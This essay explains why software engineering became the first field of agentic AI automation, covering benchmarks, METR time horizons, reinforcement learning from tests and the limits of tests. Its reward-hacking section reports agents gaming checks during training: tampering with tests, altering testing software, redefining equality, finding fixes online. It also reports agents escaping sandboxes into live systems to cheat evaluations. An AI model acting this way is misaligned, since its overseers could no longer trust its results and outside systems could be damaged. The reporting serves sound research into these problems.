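# Why software engineering became the first domain of agentic AI automation

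## From code completion to coding agents: what has to be explained

Agentic AI automation means delegating whole tasks to AI systems that can act on a computer, such as by opening files, running programs and sending messages. Software engineering, the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs, was the first profession to adopt it on a large scale. In 2021, programmers' AI tools could suggest the next few lines of a program. By late 2026, programmers were giving AI tasks that would take a person hours or days, while most other office workers still consulted AI as an assistant.

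These systems run on large language models, programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on huge amounts of text and code. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write a program, and lawyers and accountants could buy access to it on the same day as programmers. Coding's lead therefore needs explaining, and it helps to begin with what programmers do with the tools.

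### One bug, fixed twice

A program is text, often spread over thousands of files. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also records every change to them. Many projects also have a test suite, small programs that check whether the software behaves as required. One test might place an imaginary order and check that the total is correct.

Suppose a shop's website promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains that it charged her for delivery on an order of exactly 50. Somewhere in the repository, a line of code checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The fix adds one character, changing `>` to `>=`. Most of the work is finding that line and making sure the change doesn't break anything else.

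Code completion is AI that suggests the next lines while a person writes a program. A programmer using it reads the complaint, guesses which files deal with delivery, opens them and finds the faulty line. As she starts to retype it, the tool shows a likely ending in grey, and she presses a key to accept it. Then she writes a test that places an order of exactly 50 euros and checks both the checkout page and the invoice. The test fails because the invoice page has its own copy of the delivery rule. She finds and fixes that copy too, runs the whole test suite, and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository for a colleague to review. The colleague sees a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes.

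A coding agent is an AI system that works on a software task by reading files, editing them and running commands. Here the programmer pastes in the complaint and asks for a fix. The agent searches the repository for the word "delivery", reads three files, writes the 50-euro test, runs it and gets a failure. It edits the line and runs the test again. The invoice check still fails, so it searches for a second copy of the rule, corrects that, runs the whole suite and opens a pull request. Each of these actions by the agent is a tool call. Software around the model returns the result of each call to it, the model produces the next call, and the loop continues until the model stops. The agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the programmer can reset if something goes wrong.

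The programmer made every decision when she used code completion, and the AI saved her some typing. She made only two decisions when she used the agent, to hand over the complaint and to accept the repair. The AI's autonomy, meaning how much it does between one human decision and the next, has grown from typing a few characters to making a dozen or so tool calls.

In ordinary use, coding agents work in much shorter stretches than the overnight runs some stories describe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's message and its next stop. In January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

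### From Copilot to Claude Code

Code completion reached a wide public through Copilot, which the code-hosting site GitHub released as a preview in June 2021. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex, a model whose name OpenAI reused in 2025 for a quite different product. According to *Historical Foundations*, a University of Virginia lecture on coding agents, the 2021 model solved about 29% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, as judged by each problem's tests. GPT-3, a general model without the extra training on code, solved almost none. Models in 2021 could therefore write short pieces of correct code, but they wrote in a single pass and had no way to check whether the result was correct.

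Chatbots changed this only slightly. From 2023 programmers could ask for code in plain English, but they still copied the answer into their own files, ran it, and copied any error message back to the chatbot.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., October 2023) introduced a harder test. It collected 2,294 real problem reports from 12 public Python repositories, each with the pull request in which a human had solved the problem. The model is given the report and the repository and has to edit the files. It gets credit for a problem only if the edited repository passes automated tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

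Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists vague problem descriptions, tests so specific that they could reject a sound repair, and software that was difficult to set up. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers released a cleaner selection, SWE-bench Verified, and by the end of that year the leading agents were solving about half of its problems or more, according to the University of Virginia lecture. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes models as going from low single digits to nearly perfect scores within two years. Part of that rise comes from the fairer selection, since the 2% and the 50% are scores on different sets of problems, but the change of problems can't explain all of it. A high score shows only that the model can repair a described fault in a public Python project where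 tests exist to confirm the repair. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can decide which faults are worth repairing, or whether the project's maintainers would want the code.

Companies began to sell coding agents before they worked well. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it marketed as the first AI software engineer. Devin could read, edit and run code in a loop, but the models used in such agents at the time still failed on most realistic tasks.

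The agents that programmers adopted in large numbers came a year later. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a command-line tool, which users control by typing into a text window. OpenAI released its agent, Codex, in April. A web browser version of Claude Code came out in October, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

Many programmers date the real change to November 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), a programmer with 25 years' experience says each model was only a little better than the one before. Earlier agents had written code that mostly worked but needed close watching, while the new ones did what he asked almost every time.

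A small, gradual improvement in how reliably an agent completes each step can feel like crossing a threshold when a task has many steps. If one wrong step ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real agents can catch and repair some of their errors.

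It is less clear that there was a threshold than the programmers' stories suggest. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, as judged by Claude itself, and the number of times staff had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But among Claude Code's users in general, the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly from October to January, with no jump at each new model. Anthropic reads this smooth growth as a sign that trust, bolder requests and a better product mattered as well as better models, which seems right.

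By late 2026, AI companies were using agents heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic sells the agents and has reorganized its work around them, so the ratio is a poor guide to an ordinary firm. The broader public uses agents far less, as the OpenAI figures below show.

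### How long a task can a model complete?

SWE-bench stopped being informative once models solved nearly all of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the measure that largely replaced it. METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, several times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve assumes that each doubling of the human time cuts the agent's odds of success by the same factor. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a five-hour horizon is often misread as meaning that the agent runs for five hours, when it usually finishes several times faster than a human would.

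The figures in the table come from four accounts of METR's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (emptysqua.re) reviews the original paper, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is by a researcher at METR. The other two are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and a press report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date | Length of task it completes half the time | Account |
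|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | emptysqua.re |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | 50 minutes (Anthropic puts it at about an hour and a half) | emptysqua.re |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

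The original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. Faisal's report of the November 2026 update gives 3.6 months.

The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend is much more reliable than the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another, would shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The longest horizons are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For a later model, GPT-5.6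 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours if it counted runs in which the model broke the rules as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Human time is also an imperfect unit for measuring how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The improvement from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, just before coding agents took off, was largely within this easier range, so the models of early 2025 may have been less far ahead of those of 2024 than the difference in minutes suggests. Human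 time still matters most to users, because a tool that can do a half-hour job is worth delegating to, while one limited to four-minute jobs hardly is.

A week of work on the test is not equivalent to a week of somebody's job. METR's original tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and they can be scored by computer. METR compares the human times with those of a new hire who does not know the project. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from such tests with OpenAI's figures for real research work inside the company, and found that the extrapolations were 33 times too long at 80% reliability. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design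 new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on office work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

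METR has also found that the length of tasks that AI models can complete is growing exponentially in fields other than software, though from different levels. This makes it more puzzling that so much of the delegation happened in software.

### How much of the delegated work is coding?

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which examined Claude Code and the public API that other firms use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude sort them by field. Nearly 50% were in software engineering. No other field, including business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, made up more than a few percent.

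The sample of almost a million tool calls is large enough that chance is not a concern, but the data have three other limitations. They come only from Anthropic, whose models may attract programmers more than its rivals' do. A model classified the calls, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not check the classifications against the underlying data. Counting tool calls also favours coding, because a software task tends to involve a long series of file edits and test runs, while an agent that sorts an email may need only one or two calls.

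If an average coding task takes five times as many calls as an average task elsewhere, coding's 50% of calls would represent only a sixth of all tasks. Coding would still lead, since a field with 5% of calls would have about 8% of tasks. Coding tasks would have to take ten times as many calls for that field to draw level. The 50% is therefore not a reliable measure of coding's share of delegated work, but we can be fairly confident that coding ranks first. The API sample also excludes Claude Code, which Anthropic analysed separately and which people use overwhelmingly for software, so a count across all of the company's products would probably put coding's share higher.

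*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a newer study using data from another provider, avoids the problem with tool calls. It classified users' requests to OpenAI's Codex up to June 2026 and averaged over users, so a long chain of edits carries no extra weight. The most common kinds of request were still for writing, understanding, checking and running code. The weakness is that Codex began as a tool for programmers and so attracted them.

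The same study has a more telling comparison between people in different jobs at organisations that use OpenAI's products. Codex, the agent, produced 26.8% of the text that the average engineer got from ChatGPT and Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average user in a legal team. Both had the chatbot, but the engineers had moved much further towards delegating work. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous four weeks. The share of those Codex users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or longer rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, although these times are a model's estimates from a small sample of users. The gap between professions may not last, as OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports faster growth among non-developers than among developers.

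### What "first" means

Computers automated other kinds of work before software engineering. Trading programs were buying and selling shares long before 2021 without a human deciding on each trade. By that year, machine translation had also taken over much routine translation, and bots were answering customers on thousands of company websites. But people had built each of those systems for one job with a fixed kind of input and output: a price signal led to an order, a sentence in one language to a sentence in another, and a question about opening hours to a prepared reply.

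The narrower claim that needs explaining is that software engineering was the first field in which people, in large numbers, delegated open-ended, multi-step professional work to general-purpose models. "Open-ended" means that nobody sets the steps beforehand. In the delivery example, neither the programmer nor the agent knew at the start that there was a second copy of the rule. "In large numbers" matters because enthusiasts tried agents on all sorts of work from early on. A person still chose the task and answered for the result, so "delegated" does not mean that the profession disappeared.

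### Two questions

This claim raises two separate questions. The first is why agents took hold in coding before other office work. The second is why this happened in about 2025 rather than in 2021, when programmers already had Copilot.

A factor that explains why software engineering came first seldom also explains the timing. Programmers had test suites, text files and repositories for decades before 2021. These may well set coding apart from law or accounting, but because they were there all along, they cannot by themselves explain the timing. Better models can explain the timing but not why coding came first, since the same models were sold to every profession and, on METR's evidence, were improving in other fields too. A full explanation needs both a lasting feature of programming and a change around 2025 that made that feature matter.

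*When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code Anthropic's engineers added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, although for the last two of those years they had chatbots that could write code. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste. Lines of code are a rough measure, and this is a single, unusual company. The models also improved over the same months, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase came from better models and how much from better ways of connecting them to the computer. Devin had such a connection in 2024 but did not set off the same shift, which suggests that both were necessary.

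Five lasting features of programming may best explain why AI agents took hold there first: code can be tested automatically, the work is done in text and can be undone, programmers have left an enormous record of their work, they are ready to try AI coding tools, and AI companies need engineers themselves. It is harder to explain the timing with any of these features, because all five were already in place when Copilot appeared.

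## The case that automatic tests made the difference

Test suites are much older than coding agents, so their existence alone can't explain the timing. Around 2025, however, AI companies found a new use for them in training models. In a review of that year quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage of model training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The reward is verifiable if an automatic check, rather than a person or a model, computes the score. Programmers had already written an enormous number of such checks for their own purposes, while most office work had nothing like them.

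### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized the argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve but is trivial to check. Checking every statement in an essay, by contrast, may take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also makes the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check.

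Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check. Most of them apply to fixing the delivery bug, in which a shop wrongly charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros.

| Property | Meaning | The delivery bug |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes. The shop promised free delivery from 50 euros, so nobody disputes the right total |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes. A test that places one order runs almost instantly, though a large project's whole suite can take far longer |
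| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | Yes. A company can test a thousand repairs on a thousand copies of the repository |
| Low noise | The result closely follows the quality of the solution | Partly. The test catches a wrong total but not clumsy code |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem | Barely. A repair passes or fails, though the number of tests it passes gives a rough ranking |

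In *Verifiability*, a short post from November 2025, Karpathy gives three conditions for an AI to be able to practise a task. The task must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. For the delivery bug, resetting means restoring the repository to its state before the repair, which takes seconds. Each attempt uses few resources, and the tests supply the reward. Wei's list has no equivalent of resetting, but resetting matters for agents because if an agent deletes a file on its first attempt, the file must be restored before the second.

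Karpathy argues that the jobs most exposed to computers in the 1980s were those whose steps people could specify exactly, such as bookkeeping, whereas the jobs most exposed to AI are those whose results people can verify. When nobody can verify the results, he argues, AI has to improve through weaker methods, such as imitating human examples, or through a lucky carry-over from other training.

Wei's evidence for his law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have at least the first four properties. He also says that a benchmark without those four would struggle to become popular. This somewhat weakens the evidence, because hard-to-check work then barely appears in benchmarks, and we can't tell from them how fast AI was improving at it. The argument about training is more convincing, because a check that runs in seconds on a thousand machines gives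 a model far more to learn from than one that takes a lawyer an afternoon.

Without tests, code can be hard to check. Wei notes that making sure somebody else's data-processing program works can take as long as writing it. Tests make checking easier because somebody has done the difficult part in advance. A programmer might spend ten minutes writing a test for an order of exactly 50 euros, and the same test can then check any number of repairs with almost no extra effort.

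### Three uses of a test

Tests can help a coding agent in three ways, each supporting a different part of the explanation. During training, tests can provide the huge number of scores a company needs without a person producing each one. While the agent is working for a user, test results can guide its next step. In the delivery example, the agent looked for a second copy of the rule after the invoice check failed. Once the agent has finished, a passing result gives a person a reason to accept the work without studying every line.

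Training can tolerate many wrong results because errors may cancel out over thousands of attempts, but a person who accepts a single repair to a payment system can't rely on this averaging. Training on tests can also help programmers who have no tests, since a model that learned on well-tested public projects presumably keeps much of its skill in a repository without a test suite. Those programmers still have to read the code or trust it unchecked.

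Using tests to score models during training could therefore explain why models became so good at coding. Programmers could also use tests to decide whether to accept a model's work, which could explain why they were willing to hand over whole tasks. Wei's and Karpathy's arguments are both about training.

### How a model learns from tests

Suppose a company uses the delivery bug as a training task. It copies the faulty repository into eight sandboxes and gives the model the customer's complaint in each. The attempts differ because the model's output is partly random. Two attempts correct both copies of the delivery rule. Three correct the checkout page but miss the invoice, two edit the wrong file, and one runs out of time. Software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that passes them all and 0 to the others.

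The next step is to compare the attempts with one another. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model that the company trained from scratch, uses a version of a common method called group relative policy optimization. It gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Two passes in eight give a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the words and tool calls in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. A larger advantage leads to a larger adjustment, up to a limit that keeps training stable. Passing attempts have a larger advantage when they are rarer. The advantage of each would have been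 +2.65 if only one attempt in eight had passed, and +0.38 if seven had.

This is a crude way to assign credit, because every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt wasted ten tool calls on irrelevant files, training makes those calls more likely too. The three attempts that repaired the checkout page lose credit for a correct edit. The method works because useful steps appear in passing attempts more often than useless ones, and over many tasks the difference adds up.

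If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Microsoft AI typically makes 128 attempts at a problem, but stops after 16 if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of those have passed. It trains only on problems with a final pass rate between 10% and 80%.

A model therefore has to succeed sometimes before tests can improve it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that if a model has no chance of producing a correct solution, this kind of training can't give it that chance. The first successes have to come from elsewhere, mainly pretraining on existing code. This may partly explain why tests made so little difference before 2025. The best model of 2023 scored about 2% on SWE-bench. If it had had a 2% chance of solving each problem, about 85% of its groups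 of eight attempts would have contained no success to learn from.

Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, tried to overcome this shortage of successes by giving the agent hints. They assembled 817 training environments, each with a task, a sandbox and tests, and had Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempt the tasks. After a failure, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a hint, such as a plan, an explanation of the error or the name of the right file, and the agent tried again. They then paired passing and failing attempts at the same task and trained Qwen to favour the passing one, rather than calculating advantages over a group. Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%, compared with 19.8% for a version trained without hints.

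The baseline weakens this result as evidence for reinforcement learning. Da and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate attempts that had passed the tests, with no failures for comparison, and it scored 20.8%. The standard deviation on each score is about 3.5 points, so the gap between 20.8% and 22.4% could easily be chance. But the imitation version also relied on tests to select the attempts it learned from, so tests seem to have helped a good deal whichever method was used to learn from them. Some of the gain may also have come from Claude, whose attempts and hints were both in the training data.

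### Turning a pull request into a training environment

Companies training the strongest models want far more than 817 environments, and they can make them from past programming work. A merged pull request provides the faulty version of a project and a repair that its maintainers accepted, often along with a description of the problem and new tests.

Microsoft AI's report explains the conversion step by step. For the delivery bug, the company would restore the repository to its state just before the repair, and an AI agent would install everything the project needs in order to run. Software would then run the tests twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the human's repair added as well. The test for an order of exactly 50 euros fails the first time and passes the second, so it can show whether a new repair works. Another test, which checks that an order of 49 euros is still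 charged for delivery, passes both times and would catch a repair that fixed the 50-euro case by making all delivery free. To earn the reward, a model's repair has to pass both kinds of test.

Very few pull requests survive this process.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of the 4.87 million |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million | |
| Merged, fewer than 15 files changed, tests included, linked to a problem report | 4.87 million | 100% |
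| An agent gets the project running | 2.08 million | 42.8% |
| At least one usable test goes from failing to passing | 745,452 | 15.3% |
| The scoring works reliably in the training system | 265,617 | 5.5% |

The last stage runs the tests several times to confirm that they fail with an empty change and pass with the human's repair, and it removes tests whose results vary between runs. The 265,617 remaining candidates come from 94,044 repositories and are about one in 380 of the original 102 million. Their problem descriptions can still be as vague as "fix things", so an agent rewrites the bad ones to tell the model what the tests will check.

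Other developers also screen out work that is too trivial to teach anything. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) includes a model prompt with instructions to reject pull requests that change only documentation, formatting or a constant. The delivery repair would pass this filter because it changes the program's logic, but a change that only raised the threshold from 50 to 60 euros would not.

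Getting old software to run is a large part of the difficulty. A project may need particular versions of dozens of other programs, and a set-up can appear to work without ever running the intended tests. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers at the Chinese company Kuaishou automated the job. One agent writes a set-up script, and another runs it in a sandbox and reports what went wrong. The system accepts a set-up only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and those tests give the same results when run again. The success rate rose from 16.5% to 57.2% with ready-made templates and a library of set-ups that had worked before. The team built over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

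Coding's advantage was therefore the amount of raw material programmers had left, rather than a supply of ready-made training tasks. A company could throw away more than 99% of this material and still have a quarter of a million tasks. Turning it into tasks also required agents that could install and run unfamiliar software, which may be another reason why this didn't happen in 2021. As agents improved, they could build more environments for training even better agents.

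The selection also means that models train on small changes with a stated problem and a test that confirms the answer. Microsoft AI's set of public pull requests excludes redesigns that touch 40 files and decisions to abandon a feature.

### What a passing test leaves out

Tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote down, unlike a computer-checked proof, which covers every case its assumptions allow, and those written cases may not match what people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, but the new program regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on request instead of storing them. It still passed every correctness test because nobody had specified that the database must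 store what its users put in.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR researchers asked four maintainers from three public projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each submission. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so the reviews were noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Some objections were about style, but reviewers also found code that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else.

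An earlier, smaller METR comparison from August 2025 had a starker result on harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks from two large public projects. Reviewers read 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, a tiny sample, but the reviewers estimated that even these needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

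The agents in both studies had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the complaints, and newer models may do better anyway. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 717 agent-written pull requests, concludes that whether a request is merged is a poor guide, taken alone, to how well the agent performed, partly because projects reject changes for reasons to do with their own workflow. METR's figures still seriously weaken the idea that tests let people accept work unread. On these projects, someone who merged every passing change would have let in a lot of code that the maintainers didn't want.

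Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model had trouble with. But the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500, so the overall rate is at least that high.

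OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have such thin tests that an incomplete repair can pass. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, the broken tasks it passes make up at least 10% of the total. Thin tests, lucky guesses or memorization could explain those passes. OpenAI found that models could recite some of the original repairs from the older benchmark.

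### Reward hacking

During training, a weak test gives a misleading score and also makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. Earning the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Microsoft AI looked for it using a monitoring model and human reviewers, and found three main kinds. Agents searched the internet for the original pull request, which contains the answer, or looked for the fix in the repository's history. They also tampered with the tests.

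The company responded by restricting internet access, deleting all history after the starting point, and restoring the test files before scoring. It also keeps the new tests hidden until the agent has finished. Some tricks are still hard to block. For example, an agent can alter the testing software itself, or change what the program counts as "equal" so that a wrong answer appears to match the right one.

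Microsoft AI doesn't say how often its agents did any of this. METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how METR counted rule-breaking runs, and the huge gap between them suggests that cheating can be common enough to distort results badly. Those figures come from an evaluation, so they don't measure how much agents cheat in training. Krentsel and colleagues cite a drastic case from July 2026, in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox and broke into live systems in "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

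### Can a flawed test still train a good model?

A test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful in training. Rad and colleagues measure the quality of a check by J, the share of good attempts it accepts minus the share of bad attempts it accepts. A perfect check has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. In their mathematical model, the average advantage of good attempts is higher than that of bad attempts by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, training makes good attempts more common and errors in the check only slow this down, but if J is below zero, the AI model gets worse.

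With perfect tests, the two good attempts in the delivery example were 2.31 ahead of the six bad ones (+1.73 against −0.58). Suppose the tests accepted 90% of good repairs and 30% of bad ones, so J was 0.6. On average 45% of the attempts would pass, σ would be about 0.5, and the difference would shrink to about 1.2. The model would learn about half as fast from this group, but still in the right direction. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and it switched from improving to getting worse at about J = 0, as they had predicted.

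Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment with several small models. They took short programming problems with three tests each and swapped every pass and fail in a random share of the groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, their main model finished within one percentage point of the version trained on correct scores. At 30% it lost about two points, and at 40% it did much worse. They evaluated the model on only 90 problems, though, and the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

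The kind of error mattered as well as the amount. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the scores of individual attempts instead of whole groups, an error rate of 10% lowered the trained model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When they replaced the tests with AI models that predicted whether the code would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a larger predicting model and 0.704 with a small one. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs.

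In the deliberately corrupted runs, the errors were random and changed each time a problem came up, whereas a thin test suite makes the same error every time. Suppose the shop's tests cover the checkout page but not the invoice. The three half-repairs now pass along with the two complete ones, and all five get the same advantage, +0.77. At first J looks healthy at 0.5, since the tests accept every good attempt and only half of the bad ones. But as training makes the failing attempts rarer, most of the remaining bad attempts are half-repairs, which always pass, and J falls towards zero. Further training on this task can't teach the model to prefer the complete repair, and may even teach it to prefer the half-repair. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when a check rewards several solutions equally, the one that was most common at the start tends to take over, and the half-repair was more common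 here.

The reply therefore works well against random errors but badly against consistent omissions, and missing requirements and thin tests are mostly consistent omissions. Developers have responded by adding judgement to the test score. The KwaiKAT Team calls passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient" for good training examples, and also rates how an agent explored the project, whether it followed the project's conventions and how honestly it reported its work. Microsoft AI combines test results with AI judges that assess, among other things, whether the agent understood the request. Tests still give developers a fairly reliable starting score with little effort, while trainers in fields without an automatic check have to start with a person or model grading against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

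## The case that programming already took place in text and in undoable steps

A model can learn from tests only if it can act on a program, and programs are unusually easy for a language model to act on. Karpathy made this argument in October 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. AI companies' API revenue had come overwhelmingly from coding, whereas Patel had expected AI to take over small tasks from consultants, accountants, and other office workers. Karpathy told him that coding was "the perfect first thing for these LLMs and agents". Language models learn mostly from text, and code, terminal commands, and error messages are all text. Programmers had also built software for handling changes to text, so when an agent edits a program, a reviewer can immediately see the diff.

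Karpathy's contrasting case was slide decks, which arrange small graphics in space. He said that nothing shows a diff for slides, so somebody would have to build it. He slightly overstated this, since PowerPoint can compare two versions of a deck. A slide file is also text underneath, and an agent can write one with code, but the text gives a box's position as coordinates. A line-by-line diff might show that a coordinate had changed from 914400 to 1371600, which means the box moved half an inch. The reviewer would still have to look at the slide to see whether the box now covers the chart.

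AI became able to produce slides, but later than it did code. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* described the new model as the company's best at producing well-laid-out slides that follow an existing template, though OpenAI gave no score for this.

### The tools behind one repair

The agent fixes the delivery bug with tools that already existed. It works in a container, a common kind of sandbox that holds a copy of the shop's software and everything needed to run it. On the command line it types `grep -rn "delivery"`, which returns every line containing that word, with its file name and line number. It changes `>` to `>=`, while version control, the system that records a repository's history, keeps the old line. If the agent mistypes the line, the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects it and shows where the mistake is. Then the agent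 runs the tests, and one fails because an invoice that should have come to 50.00 euros came to 54.90. The agent searches again, corrects the second copy of the rule, and submits the diff.

All of these results are text that can go straight into the model's input. Lawyers and accountants have good equivalents for some of the tools.

| Step | Programmer | Lawyer amending a contract | Accountant correcting the books |
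|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Command-line search of every file | Search of the firm's documents | Search of the ledger, though receipts may be scans or in somebody's inbox |
| Edit | Text editor, with version control keeping the old version | Word processor with tracked changes | A correcting entry, since posted entries normally stay in the ledger |
| Run | Container, compiler and test suite | Nothing comparable | A trial balance, which checks that debits equal credits |
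| Read the error | A message within seconds, often naming the file and line | A colleague's comments, hours or days later | A difference between two totals, with no reason given |
| Revise | Edit and run again at once | Another draft and another round of comments | Trace the difference through invoices and bank statements |
| Submit | Diff in a pull request | Redline, a marked-up comparison of two drafts | Adjusted accounts with supporting documents |

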